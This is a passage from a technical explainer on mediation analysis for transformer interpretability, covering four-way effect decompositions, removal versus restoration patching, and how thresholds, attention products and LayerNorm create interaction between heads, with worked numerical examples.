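| Prompt x | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Effect of changing the prompt | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The CDE is 0.8. INTref is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, INT is 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5, and the NIE is still 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The four parts add up to the total effect:

0.8 + 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 3.0

The bottom row makes plain that INTref and INT are the same kind of quantity. Each is the amount by which the prompt's effect grows as the head's value moves, from zero to M(x*) for INTref and from M(x*) to M(x) for INT. The product model from the previous section, Y = a + b·x + c·m + d·x·m, expresses this exactly. If x goes from 0 to 1, then

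- CDE(m0) = b + d · m0
- INTref(m0) = d · (M(x*) − m0)
- INT = d · (M(x) − M(x*))
- NIE = c · (M(x) − M(x*))

A single coefficient d produces both interactions. What distinguishes them is which stretch of the mediator's movement it multiplies.

### Putting the parts back together

Nearly every direct or indirect effect in the mediation literature is a sum of some of these parts.

| Composite effect | Parts | Enzyme example | Example head (m0 = 0) |
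|---|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | CDE + INTref | 32 points | 1.2 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | INT + NIE | 14 points | 1.8 |
| Total direct effect | CDE + INTref + INT | 42.5 points | 2.7 |
| Portion eliminated | INTref + INT + NIE | 26 points | 2.2 |
| Portion attributable to interaction | INTref + INT | 22.5 points | 1.9 |

The total effect equals NDE + TIE, and it also equals the total direct effect plus the NIE. Robins and Greenland proposed both splits in 1992, and they differ only in whether INT is part of the TIE or the total direct effect. VanderWeele's three-way version of 2013 keeps INT separate but leaves CDE and INTref together, which gives the formula TE = NDE + NIE + INT from the previous section.

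The portion eliminated is TE − CDE, the part of the effect that would disappear if the mediator were always at its reference value. Epidemiologists value it for policy questions, such as how much of a gene's harm a country would prevent by ending smoking. It is easy to confuse with the drop in output from an ordinary ablation, which sets a head to zero on the changed prompt only. For the example head, this drop is 3.2 − 0.9 = 2.3, while the portion eliminated is 2.2. They differ by 0.1 because zeroing the head also lowers the output on the baseline prompt, from 0.2 to 0.1. A head that adds the same large amount to the logit difference on both prompts would have a large drop under ablation but a portion eliminated of zero.

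### How the reference value changes the split

The choice of m0 affects the CDE and INTref but not INT or the NIE. The formulas that express INT and the NIE as differences between runs do not contain m0. VanderWeele's sums do, but they multiply the terms containing m0 by the probability that the mediator takes a given value under treatment, minus the probability that it takes that value without treatment. Each set of probabilities sums to 1 over all values, so the terms in m0 cancel.

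The example head shows how far the other two parts can move. The outputs for the average value are invented, like the rest.

| Reference value m0 | Y(x*, m0) | Y(x, m0) | CDE | INTref | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| M(x*) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Average over many prompts | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| M(x) | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

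The CDE and INTref always sum to the NDE of 1.2, but depending on the reference value, the CDE ranges from two thirds of the NDE to more than double it, and INTref can have either sign. Reporting that a head has a "negative reference interaction" is therefore uninformative without the reference value. Percentage shares also depend on the reference value. With M(x) as the reference, the four shares of the total effect are 90%, −50%, 50% and 10%. VanderWeele advises reporting shares only when all the parts have the same sign.

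When m0 is set to M(x*), the head's baseline value, the reference interaction vanishes. The CDE then equals the NDE, the decomposition needs four runs instead of six, and the four-way decomposition reduces to the three-way one. Setting m0 this way is often sensible for a network. Epidemiologists add a separate reference value because some values, such as not smoking, matter in their own right. An experimenter who compares two prompts already has a natural baseline for the head, which is its value on the baseline prompt. A separate reference value of zero is worth adding when the question is about deleting the head, for instance to shrink the network.

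### Whether the mediated interaction counts as mediated

For the example head, INT is half of the total effect, so the head carries 10% of the effect if INT counts as direct and 60% if it counts as mediated. VanderWeele leans towards counting it as mediated, because it exists only if the treatment changes the mediator. On this view, the natural split is NDE + TIE, which most mediation software computes. But he also accepts that INT is in a sense a direct effect, since the treatment has to act alongside the mediator, and that some research questions call for the NIE alone.

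Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the term often describes a recognisable process and that researchers should stop treating it as a nuisance. In one of their examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus. The inflammation can turn into cancer, but only if the reflux continues, because otherwise the tissue heals. In the pure case, the whole effect of reflux on cancer is INT. High doses of radiation damage the gonads permanently, and infertility follows whether or not the exposure continues, so the effect is pure mediation. The same contrast appears in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" circuit, where the head's contribution has no effect without "Peace" in the prompt, while the neuron's value is enough by itself.

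One of their examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one adult male in a group becomes female. The males are therefore the cause of the female, and they are also needed to fertilise her eggs. Males alone produce no offspring, so there is no direct effect. A female alone produces none either, so there is no purely mediated effect. A female cannot exist without first being a male, so there is no reference interaction. The whole effect is therefore mediated interaction, and it would be odd to ask whether the offspring are due to the males directly or to the female.

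Real cases usually combine several of these components. In prion diseases, a misfolded protein makes other unstable proteins misfold too, and the chain reaction destroys the brain. A genetic variant that makes proteins unstable causes the first misfolding and also supplies the proteins that misfold afterwards, which is mediated interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele add that the first misfolded protein might kill a few cells by itself, which would be pure mediation, and that it might come from outside the body, which would be reference interaction.

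Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, disputes the four-way split. Lee sorts people by how their mediator responds to treatment: some never have it, some gain it, some lose it and some always have it. Treatment and mediator can only interact in a treated person who has the mediator, so the interaction should cover exactly the people who gain it and those who always have it. The INT of the three-way version is zero for people who always have the mediator, although they do experience an interaction. Treatment and mediator never occur together in people who lose the mediator, yet the four-way version assigns these people an INTref of Δ and an INT of −Δ, which cancel. Lee therefore merges the two interaction terms into one, Δ · M(1), and prefers TE = CDE + NIE + (INTref + INT). For a two-way split, Lee would count INT as part of the direct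 effect, whereas VanderWeele prefers to count it as part of the indirect effect.

The argument is strong for a mediator that a person either has or lacks, the only kind Lee treats, but it does not carry over well to a head. Lee's merged interaction is the total direct effect minus the CDE, so it depends on m0. For the example head it is 1.9 with zero as the reference, 1.5 with M(x*) and 0 with M(x). With M(x*) as the reference, Lee's preferred split and the three-way version that Lee calls inappropriate give the same three numbers, 1.2, 0.3 and 1.5. Lee also concedes that no decomposition is best in general, and that the preferred grouping changes if treatment and control are swapped. This dependence on labeling is a limitation here because researchers can usually designate either prompt as the baseline.

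For networks, it seems best to report INT separately. An experimenter who patches in only one direction chooses whether the measured effect includes INT, perhaps without noticing, because a removal patch includes it and a restoration patch does not. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing joint gains, would give half of INT to each side, but this is also a convention.

### Assumptions that a network makes unnecessary

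For patients, researchers can only estimate the averages of these parts, and only under assumptions, of which VanderWeele lists four. No unmeasured factor may influence

- both the treatment and the outcome,
- both the mediator and the outcome, or
- both the treatment and the mediator,

and the treatment must not affect anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. The CDE needs only the conditions about the outcome, because it involves setting treatment and mediator to chosen values, as an experiment could do. The other three parts need all four conditions.

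*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes a case in which the CDE can be identified but the natural direct effect cannot. Ivermectin treats river blindness but sometimes provokes an immune reaction that harms the eye. In a hypothetical trial, researchers assign the drug at random and open a clinic that treats the reaction. Villagers outside the trial choose whether to buy the drug and have no clinic. The treatment is being in the trial, and the mediator is taking ivermectin. To find the CDE, one compares eyesight inside and outside the trial, separately among people who took the drug and people who did not.

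Calculating the natural direct effect requires knowing the eyesight of villagers who have the clinic but take ivermectin only if they would have bought it without the clinic. Some people accept any medicine on offer, and they would both buy the drug and use the clinic. The trial's records do not identify these people, so the available data are not enough to determine the natural direct effect.

For a network, the experimenter can run the crossed cases directly and needs none of the four conditions. A transformer violates the fourth condition for practically every component, because the outputs of earlier layers depend on the prompt, feed into the head, and also affect the model's output through paths that bypass it. Causal inference researchers call such a variable a recanting witness. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that standard experiments cannot recover the effect along a single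 path when a recanting witness is present, and the residual stream guarantees that one is.

### Reference values that the network never produces

M(x*) and M(x) are values that the head takes on actual prompts, but m0 can be any value, including one that the head may never produce, such as zero or an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues replaced heads' activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues object that no input produces such an activation, so experiments of this kind define neither an NIE nor an INT. The four-way decomposition can still use these averages as reference values, provided the experimenter runs both prompts with the heads set to them.

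The resulting CDE is exact, but it may partly reflect how later layers respond to a value that never occurred in training. Suppose that zeroing the example head disrupts the later layers on the changed prompt, so that the output is 0.3 instead of 0.9. The CDE would then be 0.2 and INTref 1.0, and the head would appear to interact strongly with the prompt even at its baseline value. The error cancels in the NDE, which stays at 1.2, and does not affect INT or the NIE. Only conclusions drawn from the CDE, INTref or the portion eliminated are at risk.

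One remedy is to take m0 from a third real prompt. This takes only one more run than setting m0 to zero, because a single run on that prompt gives the values of all the heads. However, Robins and colleagues note that there is a separate controlled direct effect for every value of the mediator, and a head has a different value for nearly every prompt. Repeating the calculation with several reference prompts shows how much the CDE and INTref vary. If they vary a lot, the division of the NDE between them depends more on the choice of reference than on the head.

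## Where interaction comes from inside a transformer

The decompositions so far hold for any system with an input, an output and something in between, so we need the architecture to determine whether INT is large in a transformer and which parts of the network produce it. A transformer adds each component's output to the residual stream, and all later computation depends on the component and its bypass only through their sum.

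### Two routes into one sum

Just after a layer's attention heads have added their outputs, the residual stream is the sum of one head's contribution, h, and everything else, r. Here r consists of the stream that entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. When the prompt changes from x* to x, h changes by δM and r changes by δB.

A patch controls only h. In a removal patch, the head keeps its baseline output, but r still carries the full effect of the new prompt past the head. In a restoration patch, h takes its new value while r stays at the baseline. Heads in the same layer read the same input in parallel, so patching one does not affect the others. For a whole MLP block, the bypass is the stream that enters the block. For a single neuron, it is that stream plus the output of the block's other neurons.

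All later layers compute the output from the sum r + h. If Ψ stands for that whole computation and z* for the sum on the baseline prompt, the four runs become four evaluations of the same function:

- Ordinary run, baseline prompt: Ψ(z*)
- Restoration patch: Ψ(z* + δM)
- Removal patch: Ψ(z* + δB)
- Ordinary run, changed prompt: Ψ(z* + δM + δB)

The four points are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δM and δB. If Ψ were linear, the step δM would change the output by the same amount from either starting corner, and INT would be zero. The head's own nonlinearity does not matter, because Ψ includes only the computation after the head. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has twelve MLP blocks and eleven attention layers after it. For a neuron in the last MLP block, only the final normalisation can produce interaction on the logit-difference scale.

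### Interaction as averaged curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues approximate the interaction, in their Theorem 3.2, with a Taylor expansion that uses the curvature of Ψ at the baseline point. Averaging the curvature over the whole parallelogram makes the formula exact:

INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

H is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the output in one direction changes as one moves in another. H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore the component's change times the average curvature times the bypass's change. In the product model of the earlier sections, the coefficient d corresponds to H̄.

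The proof of the exact formula needs only the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied twice. Let u be the fraction of its change that the component has made and v the fraction that the bypass has made, and define

g(u, v) = Ψ(z* + u·δM + v·δB)

The four runs are the values of g at the corners of the unit square. With the component held at u, moving the bypass all the way changes the output by D(u) = g(u, 1) − g(u, 0). INT is D(1) − D(0), which equals the integral of D′(u) from 0 to 1. D′(u) is itself a difference between v = 1 and v = 0, so it too is an integral, and therefore

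INT = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂u∂v du dv

By the chain rule, the integrand is δMᵀ H δB, with H evaluated at z* + u·δM + v·δB. Since δM and δB do not depend on u or v, they come out of the integral and leave the average of H. The argument requires Ψ to be smooth, which holds for GPT-2 because its activation function and softmax are smooth and a small constant keeps the normalisation from dividing by zero.

A bound follows at once:

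|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · K · ‖δB‖

where the bars denote the length of a vector and K is the strongest curvature anywhere on the parallelogram. To see the first factor at work, Vaidvanathan and colleagues took six heads from the indirect-object circuit and moved each head's activation gradually from one prompt's value towards the other's. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, upwards for some heads and downwards for others.

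Under the formula, INT is zero if either the component or its bypass does not change, or if Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant) over the whole parallelogram. A head that only detects repeated names meets the first condition when the baseline prompt has the two names swapped. INT can also be zero because the curvature lies in directions that the two changes do not share, or because positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram cancels negative curvature in another.

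The Taylor version measures curvature only at the baseline point, so it is accurate for small changes but can miss the whole interaction if the network is flat near the baseline and curves further away. The simplest example is a neuron that is inactive on the baseline prompt.

### Thresholds and saturation

The table below shows how a few simple operations combine two contributions, s from the component and t from the bypass. Both s and t are 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the changed prompt.

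| Operation | Neither changes | Only t changes | Only s changes | Both change | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: s + t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold: ReLU(s + t − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Saturation: min(s + t, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Product: s · t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Normalisation: s/√(s² + t² + 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |

ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron's input is a weighted sum over the residual stream, so it adds s and t regardless of their source. With a threshold of 1, neither contribution alone activates the neuron but both together do, so it acts as an AND gate. All of its curvature is on the line s + t = 1, where it switches on, and INT measures how much of that line lies inside the parallelogram. If the threshold is 0.5, INT falls to 0.5. If it is 0 or 2, INT is zero, because the neuron is effectively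 linear or silent, respectively, in all four runs. A neuron therefore creates interaction only when the change of prompt takes it across its threshold. GPT-2's neurons have a smooth activation function that spreads the bend over a band, so these cases are less sharply separated, but the same principle applies.

For the same kind of neuron, the sign of INT depends on whether the two contributions push in the same direction. Suppose the threshold is 0, the component's contribution s rises to 1, and the bypass's contribution t falls to −1. Changing the component alone activates the neuron, but changing the bypass as well returns its output to 0, so INT is −1.

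A single ReLU neuron can produce saturation, since min(s + t, 1) equals s + t − ReLU(s + t − 1). The residual stream carries the sum s + t, and a neuron with threshold 1 and a negative output weight subtracts the excess, which gives the OR arrangement.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections inside language models into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, where contributions sum. They build one circuit with removal patches and another with restoration patches. Connections found only in the removal circuit belong to AND gates, those found only in the restoration circuit belong to OR gates, and those found in both belong to ADDER gates. This follows from the asymmetry that Heimersheim and Nanda described for their small circuits. In the models they examined, OR gates usually joined backup paths for the same function, and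 AND gates joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

However, the labels depend on how large an effect the experimenter requires for a connection to count. If this cut-off is stricter for one kind of patch, ordinary sums end up labelled as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues introduce a misalignment score to detect this. A neuron with a threshold of 0.5 is also hard to label, because it is halfway between a sum and an AND. INT measures this intermediate degree of interaction, which a gate label rounds off.

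### Attention multiplies its inputs

An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token it can attend to, then scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of query and key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as bilinear, which means it is linear in the query for a fixed key and linear in the key for a fixed query, but not linear when both vary.

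If a patched component affects the query of a later head and the bypass affects its key, the head's score contains the product s · t, which has an INT of +1. Unlike a neuron, which curves only near its threshold, a product has the same mixed curvature everywhere, so the interaction remains at any baseline as long as both factors change.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) breaks the attention score down further. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, each with its own strength. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. Each pair contributes the product of its two strengths, multiplied by a number fixed by the head's weights. Constants in the representation add terms with a single feature, which allow each route to have some effect by itself.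 For example, (0.5 + s)(0.5 + t) equals 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.25 in the four runs, so each route now has an effect of 0.5 alone, and INT is still 1.

How many pairs matter depends partly on how many dimensions the head has. Lee and colleagues trained single heads to find one item among sixteen by matching two hidden features of the item against a query. Swapping both features between the right item's key and another item's key moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping equally large random parts of the keys moved far less. When the head had enough dimensions, each part of a feature in the query interacted almost only with its counterpart in the key. With too few dimensions, the features overlapped, and parts of one interacted with parts of the other. If large models do the same, two routes carrying unrelated information could interact in a head because they share its limited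 dimensions. Lee and colleagues leave open how often that happens in real models.

Softmax then converts the scores to attention weights, which adds another nonlinearity. Suppose the component and the bypass each raise a token's score by 2, from a starting value of 0, and one other token competes for attention. If the competitor's score is 0, the first token's weight is 0.50 at the start, 0.88 after either change alone and 0.98 after both, so INT is −0.28. If the competitor's score is 4, the weights are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and INT is +0.28. The score changes are additive in both cases, so the interaction comes from softmax, which acts like a threshold when a token starts far behind and saturates once it is ahead.

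Finally, the head multiplies the attention weight by a value vector computed from the token it attends to. The prompt change may reach the query, key and value by different routes, so one late head can create interaction among three earlier components at once.

### Normalisation divides by everything

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before every attention layer and every MLP block, and once more before computing the logits. This operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division is nonlinear. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so adding anything to the stream generally changes how much LayerNorm scales everything else in it.

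In the last row of the table, s is a contribution along the direction that the output depends on, t is a contribution at right angles to it, and the 1 under the root stands for the rest of the stream. The bypass change t has no effect on its own, because there is nothing along the output direction for it to rescale, but it cuts the component's effect on the output from 0.71 to 0.58. Adding the two separate effects would therefore give 0.71. The Taylor shortcut would also give no interaction, because the mixed curvature at the starting point is zero here.

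An interaction of −0.13 is modest beside the others, but normalisation affects nearly every component. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured normalisation's influence by removing it. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and briefly retrained the model after each step. All four sizes of GPT-2 still worked, with slightly higher prediction error.

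They then examined direct logit attribution, a popular shortcut that estimates a head's direct contribution to the logits while treating the final LayerNorm's divisor as constant. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared its estimates for GPT-2 small with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream. The estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the true effect. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was exactly zero.

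The 49% figure does not measure INT, because it compares a head's output with no output at all, rather than with its value on a baseline prompt, and concerns the logit of one token. A changed divisor rescales everything in that logit, including whatever is common to all tokens, so the error for a logit difference could well be smaller. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which approximates a patch by multiplying the component's change by the slope of the output. They had reason to expect it to be more accurate without LayerNorm, but it did not improve significantly. The neurons and attention layers are evidently nonlinear enough on their own to make a linear estimate inaccurate.

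*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a clean example of the effect of normalisation, using a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Attention and MLP run in parallel within each layer of that model, so the final LayerNorm is the only later component that can respond to the head's removal. Setting the head's output to zero could still raise the logit difference, even where the head's direct contribution was positive.

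For example, suppose the rest of the stream contributes 1 along the answer direction and 1 at right angles to it, and the head adds 0.1 along the answer direction and 1 in a third direction, perpendicular to both. The normalised output along the answer direction is 1.1/√(1.1² + 1 + 1) = 0.61 with the head and 1/√2 = 0.71 without it. The head lowers the output because it increases the stream's norm by a larger proportion than it increases the component along the answer direction.

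### How large the interaction is

Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every attention head in several models by its average restoration effect (NIE) and its average removal effect (TIE), which differ by exactly the average INT. They then compared the two rankings of heads with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Change from the baseline prompt | Rank correlation of NIE and TIE |
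|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one noun, singular or plural | 0.989 |
| Indirect object, swapped names | one name | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one word, such as "nurse" to "man" | 0.826 |
| Greater-Than | the last two digits of a year | 0.517 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | all the names | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should assign higher probability to endings above 32. The baseline prompt has 01 in place of 32.

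These figures show that the direction of patching can change which heads look important, but they measure the size of INT imperfectly. If every head's removal effect were three times its restoration effect, the correlation would be 1 even though interaction made up two thirds of every removal score. The correlation could also be low when the two directions agree closely about the few heads that matter. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and if most of them barely affect a task, tiny differences determine their order and could lower the correlation to 0.5.

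The two indirect-object rows show that a larger effect can come with a smaller interaction. Swapping the names produces roughly twice the total effect of using unrelated names, but the two kinds of patch agree far better. With swapped names, the heads that respond only to repetition hardly change between prompts, so they contribute little to the interaction. The choice of baseline prompt therefore partly determines how much interaction there is.

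Interaction is much weaker in models built with Tracr, a compiler that translates a short human-written program into transformer weights, so researchers know in advance how the network works. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that INT was very small in these models and attribute this to the networks being piecewise linear. Piecewise linearity alone does not guarantee additivity, since the threshold neuron is piecewise linear too. Where INT is absent, the prompt changes either stay within one linear piece or never bring the component and its bypass together. Researchers use compiled models to test methods for locating important components, but a method that ignores interaction can do well on these models and still fail on a trained language model.

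### Why heads looked additive on Winobias

Vig and colleagues had reported something close to the opposite in 2020. Their evidence for additivity came from a separate experiment from the nurse and neuron comparison described earlier. It used Winobias, a set of sentences built to test how a model resolves pronouns, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he", and the outcome is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring".

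For the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small, the direct and indirect effects added up to approximately the total effect. The same was true for the top heads of Transformer-XL and XLNet, and for all the heads patched at once in each size of GPT-2 tested. In every size but the smallest, the indirect effect through all the heads together was more than half of the total effect.

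Vig and colleagues tested the condition behind this result, which is that setting a head to its new value changes the output by the same amount on either prompt (their Equation 11). In the terms used here, this means that TIE = NIE, or INT = 0. They plotted one effect against the other for every head on every example, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78.

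A slope so close to 1 means that the two effects were nearly equal on average. With this R², about a fifth of the variation is unexplained, so the removal effect often differed from the restoration effect for individual heads and sentences. The finding is solid for averages over these sentences, but it does not establish that the heads and their bypass were independent in each sentence.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the additivity to the prompts. Changing one word moves the activations only a little, which makes INT small under their second-order approximation. Their results only partly support this. The gender-bias prompts in the table differ in a single word, and the correlation between the two rankings is fairly high at 0.826, though lower than the 0.919 for a swapped name. But the Greater-Than prompts differ from their baselines in only two digits, and the correlation is 0.517.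 A small edit to the text can evidently cause a large change in the activations, or a modest change in a strongly curved region. The gender-bias figure also comes from prompts that change the profession, while Vig and colleagues found additivity on prompts that change the pronoun.

Their method of patching probably matters more. Vig and colleagues replaced a head's attention weights, not its output. The pronoun is the last word of the prompt, and GPT-2 attends only to the current token and earlier ones, so every token before the pronoun has the same vectors in both versions of the sentence. The head therefore mixes almost the same value vectors whichever weights it uses at the pronoun. This nearly removes one of the products described above, the weight times the value. In the profession prompts, the changed word comes early, and the change spreads to every token after it.

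The effect they were decomposing was also small. In GPT-2 small, changing the pronoun raised the ratio by about 25% on average, or roughly 0.2 in logit difference, compared with 4.6 for changing "nurse" to "man". For changes this small, the relative change in a ratio nearly equals the change in its logarithm, so using a ratio as the measure added little interaction. The small effect cannot fully explain the additivity, though, because the sums were also approximately right in GPT-2 XL, where the ratio about doubled. Patching the heads' full outputs on the same Winobias sentences, with the logit difference as the measure, would show how much of the additivity came from patching only the attention weights.

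## Adding up effects over many heads or neurons

The decompositions so far split the effect of a prompt change between one component and the paths that bypass it. Researchers usually score every head or neuron separately and rank the scores, and they often add the scores up to see how much of the total effect the top ones cover. The equation TE = NDE + NIE does not justify adding them, because it applies to a single component and holds when that component's INT is zero. Whether the effects of many components sum to their joint effect, or to the total effect, depends on how the components relate to one another.

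Either kind of additivity can hold without the other. Suppose the change of prompt affects the output only through component A, A affects the output only through component B, and every step is linear. INT is then zero for both components. But patching either one alone produces the total effect, so their effects sum to twice the total.

For the opposite case, take an output that is the AND of two components plus the OR of two others, where all four components are 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the changed one. The total effect is 2. Restoration patches give an effect of 0 for each AND component and 1 for each OR component. Removal patches give 1 for each AND component and 0 for each OR component. The restoration effects and the removal effects each sum to the total effect, although every component has an INT of +1 or −1.

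### Expanding a joint effect

Let R(A) be the removal effect of component A, the drop in output when A keeps its baseline value on the changed prompt, and let R(A, B) be the drop when A and B both do. The cross-interaction is whatever the two single effects leave unexplained:

R(A, B) = R(A) + R(B) + xINT(A, B)

If A is the example head from the earlier sections, removing it lowers the logit difference from 3.2 to 1.4, so R(A) is 1.8. Suppose that removing a second head, B, lowers the logit difference by 0.9, and that removing both lowers it by 2.1. The cross-interaction is then 2.1 − (1.8 + 0.9) = −0.6. Removing either head first reduces the other's effect by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3 for B and from 1.8 to 1.2 for A.

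A third head, C, brings two more pairs and one term for all three heads together:

xINT(A, B, C) = R(A, B, C) − R(A, B) − R(A, C) − R(B, C) + R(A) + R(B) + R(C)

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Removal effect | New term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0 | – |
| A | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 1.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 2.4 | +0.2 |
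| B and C | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.6 | 2.6 | −0.1 |

The last column sums to 2.6, which is the joint effect. The three single effects sum to 3.1, which is more than both the joint effect and the total effect of 3.0.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. The joint removal effect of a set of components equals the sum of the single removal effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more:

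R(C) = Σ R(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the components M in C, and the second over the subsets T. The cross-interaction of a subset T is the alternating sum of the removal effects of all the sets S inside it:

xINT(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) R(S)

Substituting this definition into the expansion shows why it works. If S lacks k of the components in C, R(S) appears with alternating signs, and its coefficients add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero unless k is zero, so only R(C) remains. Like the decomposition of the total effect, the expansion is therefore arithmetic and holds for any network. The same expansion works for restoration patches on the baseline prompt, but xINT always refers to removals.

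Two components have one cross-interaction, three have four, 26 have about 67 million, and 144 have more than 10^43, so a full enumeration is feasible only for small sets. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) covers all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in the indirect-object circuit. The strongest redundancy was between duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence, and induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Three of the ten heads had almost no effect when removed one at a time but had substantial synergy in pairs.

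Grouping avoids the enumeration. If C and D are two sets with no members in common, then

R(C and D together) = R(C) + R(D) + xINT(C, D)

where xINT(C, D) is the sum of every cross-interaction, of any order, that involves members of both sets. Four runs are enough to measure it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove the same result for a single head and a set, using all the logits instead of one logit difference. If one removes a set first and then measures the head's effect again, the change in that effect equals the sum of all the interactions linking the head to the set.

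Because each removal effect is NIE + INT, the expansion can also take the form

joint effect = Σ NIE + Σ INT + Σ xINT

The three sums describe overlapping effects. In an AND of two components, both NIEs are zero and both INTs are +1, but the INTs count the same dependence twice, once for each component. The cross-interaction of −1 removes the double count, giving the correct joint effect of 1. In an OR, the NIEs are 1 each, the INTs are −1 each and the cross-interaction is +1. A negative INT can therefore occur with a positive cross-interaction, so reading either sign as "redundancy" requires specifying which quantity it belongs to.

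### Five patterns

Five simple arrangements of two components show different values the sums can take. In each, both components have value 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the changed prompt, and the total effect is 1.

| Pattern | Output | Sum of restoration effects | Sum of removal effects | INT of each | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent addition | A/2 + B/2 | 1 (equal) | 1 (equal) | 0 | 0 |
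| Redundancy | A OR B | 2 (above) | 0 (below) | −1 | +1 |
| Conjunction | A AND B | 0 (below) | 2 (above) | +1 | −1 |
| Serial chain | B, where B copies A | 2 (above) | 2 (above) | 0 | −1 |
| Cancellation | 1.5·A − 0.5·B | 1 (equal) | 1 (equal) | 0 | 0 |

Removal patches alone cannot distinguish a chain from a conjunction, because in both, removing A, B, or both lowers the output by 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, following Heimersheim and Nanda, describe serial dependence as an AND structure, which is reasonable for removals. Restoration patches can distinguish the two structures, because restoring A alone brings back the output of a chain but not of a conjunction.

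Similarly, restoration patches alone cannot distinguish a chain from a redundant pair, because restoring either component, or both, gives an output of 1 in each case. Removals can distinguish them, as can restoring A while holding B at its baseline value. This last experiment leaves the output at 0 in a chain, since A acts only through B, but raises it to 1 in a redundant pair.

Cancellation produces no interaction, but it leads to mistakes when a paper lists only the components that help. In the table, the helpful component alone accounts for 150% of the total effect. The signed effects add up to the total only if the list also includes the component that lowers the output.

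Although the pattern determines the sums, different patterns can produce the same sums. Both sums can equal the total under independence, under cancellation, or under the mixture of an AND and an OR described at the start of the section. Real sets of heads contain several patterns at once, and their deviations can offset one another.

Other patterns are possible besides these five. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three components are 1. Restoring any one component has no effect because one is too few, and removing any one has no effect because the other two are enough. Both sums are therefore zero, although the total effect is 1. In the expansion, the three single effects are 0, the three pairwise cross-interactions are +1 each, and the three-way term is −2. Leaving out the three-way term would give a predicted joint effect of 3.

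### Counting one effect several times

Effects can fail to add up even in a fully linear network when its components act in series, as a transformer's layers do. Suppose such a network has twelve layers. The change of prompt alters the stream by 1 along the direction that the output depends on, and each layer adds a quarter of whatever change reaches it. After twelve layers, the change is 1.25^12, or about 14.55, which is the total effect.

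A patch on any one layer's output, in either direction, has an effect of 0.25 × 1.25^11, or about 2.91. The effects are equal because later layers add more but have fewer layers after them to amplify what they add. The twelve effects sum to 34.9, which is 2.4 times the total effect, although every layer has an INT of exactly zero. The sum is too large because it counts some of the same growth more than once. For example, part of what the twelfth layer adds is a response to what the first eleven added, and the effects of patching those eleven already include that response.

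One can rule out this kind of double counting by summing across a single layer and including its bypass. Just after a layer's heads have added their outputs, the stream is the baseline value z* plus a change δᵢ from each head and a change δr from everything that entered the layer. With Ψ for the computation that follows, the total effect is

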